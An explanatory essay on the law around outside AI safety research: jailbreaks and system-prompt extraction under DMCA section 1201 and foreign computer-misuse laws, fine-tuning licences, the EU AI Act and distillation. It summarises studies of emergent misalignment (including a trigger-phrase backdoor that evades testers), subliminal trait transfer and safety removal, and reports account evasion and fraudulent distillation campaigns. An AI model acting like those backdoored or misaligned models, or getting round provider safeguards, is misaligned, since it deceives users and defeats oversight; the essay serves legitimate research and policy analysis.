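Under Section 1201, the DMCA's anti-circumvention rule, a measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work if, in ordinary operation, a person must supply information or apply a process, with the owner's authority, to gain access. A password is the standard example. Circumvention includes avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure. To show a violation, an AI company would therefore have to identify a copyrighted work, a measure that controls access to it, and an act that circumvented the measure.

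Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption have the burden of showing that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a class of works during the next three years.

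One of these exemptions already covers good-faith security research on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner or operator has agreed to the test. It can therefore help someone who runs a model on their own machine, but it does not cover an uninvited test of a model on a rival's servers, even if the researcher is looking for a conventional security flaw.

### The 2024 petition for AI research

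In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, the bug-reporting company HackerOne and a group of academics backed the request and widened it to "trustworthiness" research, which includes work on discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. The Register refused the request, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records the arguments and the reasons for the refusal.

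Supporters said that researchers faced account requirements, rate limits, and filters on prompts and answers. Bypassing any of these might violate section 1201, they said, and fear of liability was discouraging researchers. They argued that the research copied very little and any copying would be fair use. They also proposed safeguards, including a requirement to work in an environment designed to avoid harm. Their draft expressly preserved CFAA liability.

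Groups representing copyright owners and app developers opposed the exemption. Some objected to its breadth, including the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, which worried that it would cover any disc player with AI inside. A better objection was that supporters had not identified an access control that researchers needed to break. Opponents said that the real obstacle was terms of service, and that the Copyright Office had no power to excuse a breach of contract.

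The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It wanted to drop the supporters' requirement that researchers own the device or have the operator's permission, because most of this research takes place on someone else's servers without permission. It also rejected the argument that the contracts made section 1201 irrelevant. Penalties for breaching a user agreement may be lower than those under section 1201, so a researcher might accept the contractual risk but still be deterred by the statute.

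The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption for two reasons, and the Librarian followed her advice. First, the companies' control over their own services caused the difficulties that researchers described, so an exemption would not stop a company from closing an account, withdrawing a model or hiding part of its output. Second, the research probably did not involve circumvention, so there was nothing to exempt. She also doubted that the research infringed copyright, but if it did, all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers. She thought the work valuable and said that Congress might wish to act.

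Much of the dispute was about evidence. One study had limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspended accounts. The study did not say that the researchers would have evaded the suspensions if US copyright law had allowed it. The image generator Midjourney repeatedly banned a researcher who had reported that it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts, which were also banned, but still finished the project. The Register found no sign that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim over the new accounts. The record also included several jailbreak studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard that had gone ahead without apparent trouble.

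Supporters replied that the Office had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof in earlier rounds. The Register agreed that such proof was not always necessary, but thought its absence mattered more when the legal threat was itself so doubtful. Deterrence is hard to document because a project that nobody starts usually leaves no record. Even so, fear of losing accounts explains the examples in the record at least as well as fear of section 1201 does, and an exemption would have removed only the fear of section 1201.

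### Which techniques the Register thought were lawful under section 1201

At a meeting in August 2024, supporters of the exemption asked the U.S. Copyright Office to say so explicitly if it concluded that the barriers they faced were not access controls under the statute. The Office largely did so when it refused the exemption, and that may help researchers nearly as much as the exemption would have.

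- Accounts. A login system is plainly an access control, but a researcher who enters a valid password has not bypassed it. The Register found that opening a new account, or using one in breach of the terms, is not circumvention. Most of the district courts that have considered valid credentials agree. She added that she was not approving of the conduct.
- Rate limits. These require a user to refrain from doing something, whereas an access control requires the user to supply something. A program that pauses when the service tells it to slow down is complying with the limit. The Register thought that changing network addresses did not appear to be circumvention either, but she had little evidence about it.
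- Filters and refusals. A user does not need a key to get an answer, because a nearly unlimited range of ordinary prompts will produce one. In the Register's view, a jailbreak prompt goes through the same process as any other prompt, even when it defeats the purpose of the safeguard.
- Fine-tuning. Training a model to refuse is unlikely to be an effective access control, partly because harmless fine-tuning can weaken the refusals by accident. The Register said that a claim based on fine-tuning would face "several challenges", which is less than saying it would fail.

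NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreaks. Many companies place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and some train the model not to reveal them. NTIA thought that tricking the model into disclosing those instructions would be circumvention. This argument is stronger than the general argument that jailbreaking is circumvention, because a system prompt is a piece of writing that may qualify for copyright, it exists before the researcher uses the model, and the model's refusal to reveal it keeps ordinary users from seeing it. The Register answered only that jailbreaking "as described in the record" was unlikely to be circumvention.

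She also conceded that one kind of attack, which adds seemingly random text to a prompt, looked more like traditional circumvention than the others, though she doubted that it was legally different. She did not decide whether copyright protects a model, or whether users of an online service ever gain access to the model itself. Her reasoning does not protect someone who breaks into a login system, which could violate section 1201.

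Her analysis covers only models offered as online services. Supporters had cited research on downloaded models such as Llama 2, but gave no example of section 1201 hindering it, so she left those models out. A researcher testing a downloaded model therefore has to rely on the ordinary wording of the statute and, for security work, the existing exemption.

Courts do not have to follow the Register, and companies still argue for a wider reading. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, which collects and resells search results, alleging that it violated section 1201 by bypassing defences against automated traffic. A court that accepted this theory could apply it to some of the barriers around AI services, and researchers would then need the exemption that the Register considered unnecessary.

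For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives 24 August 2026 as the deadline for new petitions. The Office's notice of 28 October groups the proposals it received into ten classes and describes what they cover. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition and will go through the full process. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030.

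A new petition would have to address a problem the Register raised at the end of her 2024 analysis. Past exemptions mostly concerned works and devices that people could already lawfully access. She said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption for uninvited tests on a company's servers, which would impose running costs on that company. She also warned that granting an unnecessary exemption could imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

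### Britain, Portugal and Germany

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no research defence. The Act makes it an offence to use a computer intending to access a program or data when the person knows that the access is unauthorised, and the maximum sentence is two years. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control it. In a 1999 case, the House of Lords held that an American Express credit analyst's permission to view some customer accounts did not extend to others, even though her computer would open them.

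A provider could therefore argue that it consents to ordinary prompts but not to attempts to defeat its safeguards. The tester's acceptance of the terms would help prove that they knew the access was unauthorised. The tester could answer that a jailbreak uses the same access as any other prompt, only for a forbidden purpose. This answer is reasonable and follows the logic of *Van Buren*, but that decision does not bind British courts.

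The CyberUp Campaign, a group of security companies and researchers, has long asked for a statutory defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. His statement did not change the Act. A defence limited to "vulnerabilities" would leave research on bias and harmful advice in much the same legal doubt as in the United States.

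In the UK, making or possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime even if the purpose is to check whether a model can produce it, so developers and charities have had no safe way to test for this. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations. The bill was in the House of Lords at the beginning of 2026. If it is enacted, testers will be protected only once further regulations are in place and ministers have authorised them. An outside researcher needs to confirm that the regulations are in force and that their own organisation is covered before running any such test.

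Portugal has gone further by adding an exemption for security researchers to its cybercrime law. Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025 and in force since April 2026, protects people who access a system solely to find vulnerabilities that they did not create, and to improve cybersecurity by disclosing them. They must report what they find immediately, do no more than the purpose requires, and seek no financial gain beyond their normal pay. They must keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed. The law rules out phishing, stealing passwords and overloading a service.

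These conditions suit an independent researcher who finds a way to read other people's chats better than they suit a rival laboratory. The laboratory's staff might earn nothing beyond their salaries, but their employer could gain commercially from exposing a competitor's flaw, and an aim of improving its own product would conflict with the word "solely". A report that a model flatters its users would probably fall outside the law altogether, since flattery is hard to describe as a cybersecurity vulnerability.

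German law punishes anyone who overcomes special protection to obtain data not intended for them. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 under this rule. While investigating a fault for a client, he had found a password in a company's software, used it to open a database, and discovered that the database exposed many customers' details. Later that year the Federal Ministry of Justice published a draft reform under which such access would not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone able to fix it, and needed the access to do so. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft did not become law. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for IT security research, but researchers cannot safely rely on that promise as a defence until the criminal code changes.

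### An ordinary account, a false identity and a stolen password

The same prompts can carry very different legal risks depending on how the researcher logged in. The table assumes that neither the owner nor a statutory defence permits the test.

| How the researcher gets in | CFAA | Section 1201 | UK Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account, real name, prompts that breach the terms | Weak case against the researcher | Probably no circumvention | Unsettled; depends on what the owner has consented to |
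| False name, no earlier ban | *Sandvig* favours the researcher | Probably no circumvention | Riskier, because the owner can say it never consented to this user |
| New account after a ban and a letter refusing access | *Power Ventures* favours the owner | Probably no circumvention | Serious risk, because the researcher knows that consent has ended |
| Stolen password | Probably an offence | Most district courts say no circumvention | Probably an offence |

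Researchers can have sound reasons to use false names. A company that recognises a rival's safety team could give its account special treatment, and the team would then learn little about what ordinary customers see. Inventing a customer to open an account that anyone may have is close to the facts of *Sandvig*, but claiming a qualification that the owner checks before granting access is closer to bypassing an access control. In February 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that someone there had used a doctor's identification number to get in and then tried to extract the system prompt. These are allegations, not findings, but they show how a false identity can turn a dispute over prompts into a computer-misuse claim.

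The result for stolen passwords under section 1201 follows from *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), in which a company accused a competitor of entering its online service with a password issued to somebody else. The New York court dismissed the section 1201 claim because the competitor had used the login system in the ordinary way and had not broken it. The court let the CFAA claim proceed because the competitor had no permission to use the service.

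## Fine-tuning a rival's model

Testing a model through an account shows how it behaves as sold. To see how a little more training would change it, a researcher has to fine-tune it, either on the owner's servers or on a downloaded copy. OpenAI hosted some of the best-known fine-tuning experiments but is now closing its fine-tuning service, so outsiders who want to tune a recent model mostly have to use open-weight models, subject to their licences.

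### Which closed models customers can still tune

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, gives the dates for ending new fine-tuning jobs. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. As of 4 December 2026, a university that has never tuned an OpenAI model cannot start doing so, and active customers have about a month left to start new jobs.

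Even active customers cannot tune OpenAI's newest models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's user forum, one customer wrote that users could tune only the GPT-4.1 variants, with example answers, and o4-mini, with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead. By then OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 variant to shut down on 23 October. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so an experiment on it may reveal little about the models people use now.

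A fine-tuned model works until OpenAI retires its base model, normally with at least six months' notice. After that nobody can run it, because the customer never had the weights. Anyone who wants to check a published result has to do so before the base model is retired, or repeat the training on another base model.

Other companies have offered less. Google has sold tuning of some Gemini models through its cloud service, Vertex AI. Amazon's cloud offered tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, but Anthropic has not sold self-service tuning through its own API. Microsoft has sold tuning of some OpenAI models through Azure, so a researcher whom OpenAI turns away could try Azure instead. A rival laboratory would still face Microsoft's ban on using its AI services to improve other AI services, even indirectly.

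### What the provider screens

OpenAI runs uploaded examples through automated moderation and then tests the tuned model before the customer can use it. Either check can stop a job. The checks protect the public, but they also hinder safety research, since a dataset built to measure how quickly fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals is the kind of data a moderation filter should catch.

The filters have missed such data before. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They reported the problem to OpenAI before publishing.

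Only the customer's own organisation can use the tuned model. A researcher can publish the training data and the model's answers, but cannot give a reviewer the model or examine its internals.

### The emergent misalignment study

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, is the best example of what hosted fine-tuning can reveal. They discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned habits.

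The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on 6,000 short coding exchanges. In each one, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers had removed examples containing giveaway words such as "backdoor". They then asked the tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

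On eight chosen questions, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included praise for Nazi leaders, suggestions that AI should enslave humans, and dangerous recommendations to a bored user. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the tuned model's rate was about 6%, which better indicates how often an ordinary user would notice misaligned answers.

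The result is more convincing because two comparison models behaved normally. One was tuned on secure code. The other was tuned on the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the change. The researchers suggest that the model picked up something about the character of an assistant that would deceive a user in this way.

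The tuned model accepted only about 4% of harmful requests on a standard test, compared with about 65% for a jailbroken model, which had been trained to comply with them. In another version, the insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have judged it safe.

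OpenAI followed up with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the tuned models that drove much of the behaviour and was linked to morally questionable characters. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely undo the behaviour. Outsiders could not have done the internal analysis on GPT-4o because it required access to the model's weights.

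Open-weight models have since filled much of the gap. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models by training them on narrow sets of bad advice, such as bad medical advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. These models are useful for studying the cause, but they do not show how GPT-6 Astra or a current Claude model would respond to the same training.

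### Whether the terms allow deliberately harmful tuning

OpenAI's business terms contain no exception for making a model worse in order to study it. Fine-tuning on a dataset designed to remove a model's refusals violates their ban on bypassing safeguards, even if the researcher intends to report the result.

The insecure-code study is harder to classify. Its examples asked the model for ordinary programming help, and the researchers did not set out to defeat a safeguard. Someone who repeats the study today knows what the training does, so OpenAI could argue more strongly that they are removing a safety measure on purpose. The researcher could respond that the tuned model still refuses most harmful requests, but no court has considered the point.

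The ban on developing competing models is a smaller obstacle here, because a tuned GPT-4.1 remains on OpenAI's servers and is not a competing product. The ban becomes a larger obstacle if a rival laboratory uses the tuned model's answers to train its own product.

### What open-weight licences permit

Researchers who download a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters and keep using it after the provider retires it. Their use is governed by a licence instead of the terms of service, and licences vary widely. The two most permissive in common use, MIT and Apache 2.0, were written for ordinary software and let anyone use, change, share and sell the model.

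Meta now uses several licences. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta licensed Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces an 816-billion-parameter model under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". The main limit, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, is that a business group with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months must sign a separate agreement before it offers the model, or outputs derived from it, through an API or a similar service.

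The table groups models that share a licence. It lists older Gemma and Mistral models separately because researchers still use them and their terms are stricter.

| Model | Licence | Who needs a separate agreement or gets no licence | Training other models on outputs | Sharing a tuned version | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release; people and companies based in the EU | Allowed, but a distributed model's name must begin with "Llama" | Include the licence and a notice; display "Built with Llama" | Covers Meta's rights embodied in the model; ends if the user sues over it |
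| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Meta's own | Groups with over $20 million a year in revenue that sell access | Allowed | Custom variants allowed, subject to the revenue limit | Not mentioned in Meta's announcement |
| Muse Glimmer (2026), Gemma 4 (2026), Mistral Large 3 (2025), Qwen3 (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Allowed | Include the licence and notices; mark changed files | Express grant; ends if the user sues claiming the model infringes a patent |
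| DeepSeek R1 (2025), GLM-5 (2026) | MIT | Nobody | Allowed | Include the copyright and licence notice | No express grant |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot AI's own | Groups with over $20 million a year in revenue that sell model access, for any commercial purpose | Allowed | Include the notice; large products must display "Kimi K3" | No express grant |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Google's own | Nobody | Allowed, but a model trained to imitate Gemma falls under Gemma's terms | Pass on Google's use restrictions | No express grant |
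| Devstral 2 (December 2025) | Mistral's modified MIT | Companies with over $20 million a month in revenue, for any use | Allowed below the limit | The revenue limit passes to later users | No express grant |
| Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | Mistral's research licence | Anyone with a commercial purpose | Research only | Research only | No express grant |

Current licences rarely single out competitors. A rival's safety team can fine-tune gpt-oss or GLM-5 on the same conditions as a student. But licence limits on a company's revenue or number of users have much of the effect that competition clauses have in terms of service, because companies that train frontier models usually have large revenue and often have many users.

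Mistral's research licence is stricter in another way because it excludes use by a company's employees in their daily work. A safety team at a rival firm therefore probably could not rely on it, even for a study that made no money. The definition of non-commercial use varies between licences and countries.

The patent column matters when the owner has patented a method that the researcher would use in training. An Apache licence covers the owner's patents that using its model would necessarily infringe. It does not cover other companies' patents, or patents on a method the researcher brings to the work. The MIT licence permits people to "use" the software but does not mention patents. A researcher could argue that this permission implies a patent licence, but an explicit grant is safer.

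Permissive terms don't help if companies keep their strongest models closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary. Alibaba likewise kept Qwen3-Max closed while releasing smaller Qwen models.

Hardware is another obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, and few universities can fine-tune a model that large on their own hardware. If they use a cloud company's service instead, they have to comply with that company's terms as well as the licence.

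### Llama's 700 million users

A large company may have no right to use Llama 4 without Meta's specific approval. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company must request a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Meta released the version. Meta can refuse for any reason, and until it agrees, the company may not exercise any of the rights in the standard licence. The clause is headed "Additional Commercial Terms", but it also withholds the rights to copy and modify the model for research.

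The count includes users of all products from the company and its affiliates, whether or not they use Llama. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives users of an internet service and customers for hardware devices as examples. A ten-person safety team at Google DeepMind therefore needs Meta's permission to tune Llama 4 on a single machine, because the users of Google Search, YouTube and Android count toward its total.

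A company needs Meta's permission to use a Llama version under this clause if it had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before that version's release. Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, so the relevant month is March 2025. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the end of that month but gave no monthly figure, so its monthly total could have been above or below 700 million. Anthropic's total was far below. A company that passed 700 million later can still use Llama 4 under the standard licence, but would need permission for any subsequent version with the same clause. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has its own release date, so a company has to count its users separately for each version.

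A company over the limit could tune the weights and argue that Meta has no copyright in them, a question no court has decided. It could also get a copy from someone else and argue that it never agreed to Meta's contract. Henderson and Lemley give reasons to take both arguments seriously, but a large company's lawyers are unlikely to approve a research project that depends on either one, especially when they can suggest a model licensed under Apache 2.0 instead.

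The other option is to ask Meta for permission. Meta invites researchers, universities and others to send a detailed request if the licence prohibits what they plan to do, and it considers each case individually. It does not promise an answer by any date, and a rival that asks has to tell Meta what it intends to test.

### Kimi K3 and the cost of quoting an answer

Revenue limits resemble Llama's user limit but often leave more room for research. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 sets a revenue limit for companies that let customers run or tune language models with meaningful control over the inputs. If such a company and its affiliates earned more than $20 million in any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose". This covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and nearly every cloud company that resells models.

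The restriction is new. A year earlier, the licence for Kimi K2 only required large products to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the $20 million threshold "comically low" for cloud businesses but expect companies and researchers to be able to use K3 internally for free.

The K3 licence exempts internal use, which it defines as use that does not make the model, "its outputs, or its underlying capabilities" available to third parties. Anthropic could tune K3 on its own machines to see how quickly the refusals disappear, and that would be internal use. But if it then published a paper quoting the tuned model's answers, it would be making outputs available to third parties, and the exemption would no longer clearly apply.

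Anthropic could still argue that it needs no agreement because a safety paper has no commercial purpose. But Moonshot could point out that an AI company's research also helps sell its products. Publishing failure rates without transcripts would reduce the risk. Anthropic could also reduce it by collecting the quoted answers through Moonshot's own service or a certified partner, which the licence exempts separately. If the service offers no tuning, though, this would work only for the original model.

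A US company that signs an agreement with Moonshot also risks having the US government block its payments. Graham and Xu point out that the government has been debating ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. A government can stop a payment to a known partner more easily than it can stop people using files they already have.

### Researchers in the European Union

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds Llama's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from anyone living in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so a university in Paris has no licence to tune either. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. The text-only Llama 3.1 remains available in the EU.

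The restriction depends more on where the employer is based than on where the person lives. According to Meta, someone who lives in the EU can work with the models for a company based outside it, and that company can use developers in its own EU office. A separate EU affiliate cannot take part in development. An American laboratory could therefore let its own staff in Paris tune Llama 4, but a French laboratory could not.

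### What the EU AI Act requires of people who modify models

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems or models and place them on the market. It excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)). It also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)).

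Article 2(6) fits a university that tunes a model only for an experiment. A rival laboratory may not satisfy the word "solely" if it also uses the results to improve a product, but it can rely on Article 2(8) while the tuned version stays in the laboratory. The better view is that the tuned version is a different model which nobody has marketed yet. A literal reader could object that the original model is already on the market, and no court has ruled on this. Neither exclusion would clearly protect a team that tested a deliberately misaligned chatbot on real customers.

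A researcher who releases a tuned model may become the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission said in guidelines of July 2025 that this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

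For ordinary fine-tuning the threshold is extremely high. A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust it. Tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes

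6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10⁷) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the researcher would become a provider at one third of that, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. They have used about 1/800,000 of that amount. Reaching it with the same model would take training on about eight trillion tokens, which is a job for a large company.

If a researcher does not know how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ for a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for any other. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², after about 80 billion tokens, which is still 8,000 times the amount in the example.

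Anyone whose modification crosses the threshold must document it, publish a summary of the data used for it and adopt a copyright policy. If the original was a model with systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

Computing power is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has made a model dangerous, although it is convenient because it is a single number. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with 6,000 examples. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Someone who did this and published the weights would fall far below the Commission's threshold.

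### Private tuning and publishing the weights

A researcher who removes a model's safeguards creates little risk to the public if the tuned model stays on a secured machine where no one else can get it. Doing this does not breach an MIT or Apache licence. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, and kept those versions to itself. Anyone with enough hardware can run a similar test on gpt-oss under its licence.

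Since version 3.2, Meta's policy for Llama has banned removing safety measures, whether or not the user shares the result. Google's policy for Gemma 3 has a similar ban on overriding safety filters. A university that strips the refusals from Llama 3.3 on an isolated computer, deletes the weights and reports the failure rate to Meta has still breached the licence, unless Meta agreed beforehand. This is a good reason to choose a model under Apache 2.0 for general questions about refusals, but that does not help a researcher who needs to know about Llama in particular.

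A researcher who publishes the stripped weights must meet the licence's conditions on notices and names, and loses the protection of Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act if the release counts as placing the model on the EU market. A company's release can count even if the download is free, because the Act covers free supply in the course of commercial activity. A university that releases a model purely for other scientists has a better claim to be outside the Act.

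Nobody can take back a published model, and licence terms do little to control how people use it. In 2024, when a US agency asked how to reduce the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the uses prohibited by its Llama 2 policy. But Henderson and Lemley observe that no technique yet reliably prevents harmful modification of released weights, so a developer with such a policy can only threaten legal action after someone breaks it.

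Some experiments justify a public release. Turner and colleagues published their misaligned models so that others could study what caused the misalignment, and small models that give bad medical advice add little to what a malicious person could already do. Releasing a large model that will now help with a biological weapon is much harder to justify. A team with such a model can publish its failure rates and share the weights only with named researchers who agree to keep them secure.

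Publishing only an adapter, a small file containing the changes made by fine-tuning, is still unsafe. Anyone who has the original model can combine the two within minutes to reproduce the stripped model. Meta could also treat publishing the adapter as helping others remove Llama's safeguards, which its policy also prohibits.

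## Training a model on a rival's outputs

Distillation requires only a model's answers, whereas fine-tuning requires its weights or a service run by its owner. Several leading developers' terms forbid at least some training on their models' outputs, and during 2026 the US government began to treat distillation by foreign companies as a threat to national security. Members of Congress wrote bills on distillation with China in mind, but the bill that has advanced furthest would also cover some safety research at European universities.

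### How distillation works

The researcher sends a closed model, called the teacher, a large set of prompts and saves its answers. A second model, the student, then learns to predict those answers one token at a time. For each answer, training reduces

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If the student gave the teacher's next token a 10% probability, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. Over thousands of answers the student picks up some of the teacher's knowledge, and also its style and habits, because all of these affect which token comes next.

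Developers can also use a teacher model without copying its text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes using one model to remove bad examples from another's training data, or to grade the other model's attempts while it learns. Safety researchers also use rival models as graders, as Anthropic did with Petri. Using the grades only in a paper is not distillation, but using them to steer another model's training is, by CNAS's account.

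Training one model on another's outputs is a common technique. Black Forest Labs used it to make smaller versions of its own image generator, and OpenAI has offered tools that help business customers do the same with OpenAI's models.

Safety researchers might distil a model to check whether a teacher's bad habit reaches the student, or to reproduce the habit in a small model whose weights they can inspect. They can answer some questions only by distilling. For example, Maldonado warns in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that a student can inherit a frontier model's abilities while losing its safety guardrails. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to distil a frontier model and test the result.

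### The subliminal learning experiments

The best-known safety study of this kind, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a student model could acquire a trait from training data with no mention of it.

"Subliminal Learning" (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed every reply that was not a list of numbers in the required format. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked it for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

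A harmful trait also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, as in the emergent misalignment study. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for comparison students.

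The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and a simplified version of the paper's mathematical argument shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A student that reduces the squared difference takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between that step and the teacher's own shift is

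Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

Filtering a model's outputs may not make them safe for training other models that share its base model. This is less of a concern when a developer distills a rival's model, since the developer's model and the rival's usually have different base models.

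The owl experiment was technically distillation, but it probably broke no contract because OpenAI's older business terms made an exception for fine-tuning its own models. The researchers also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, and the exception does not cover training Qwen on OpenAI's output because Qwen is not an OpenAI model. To claim a breach in that case, OpenAI would have had to argue that a small research model competes with its products, which is a weak argument.

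### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect outputs for training. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed roughly 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

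The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary use. This helps explain why the companies look for patterns across many accounts. CNAS describes networks in which a new account replaces each one that the provider closes, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic called distillation a legitimate training method but objected to false accounts, breaches of its terms and use from regions where it does not sell Claude.

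None of the three companies appears to have published a detailed reply. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the US Commerce Department raised it with them in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

One objection from sceptics was that Anthropic was being hypocritical. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic had kept a library of pirated books, which a federal court held was not fair use. The comparison is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

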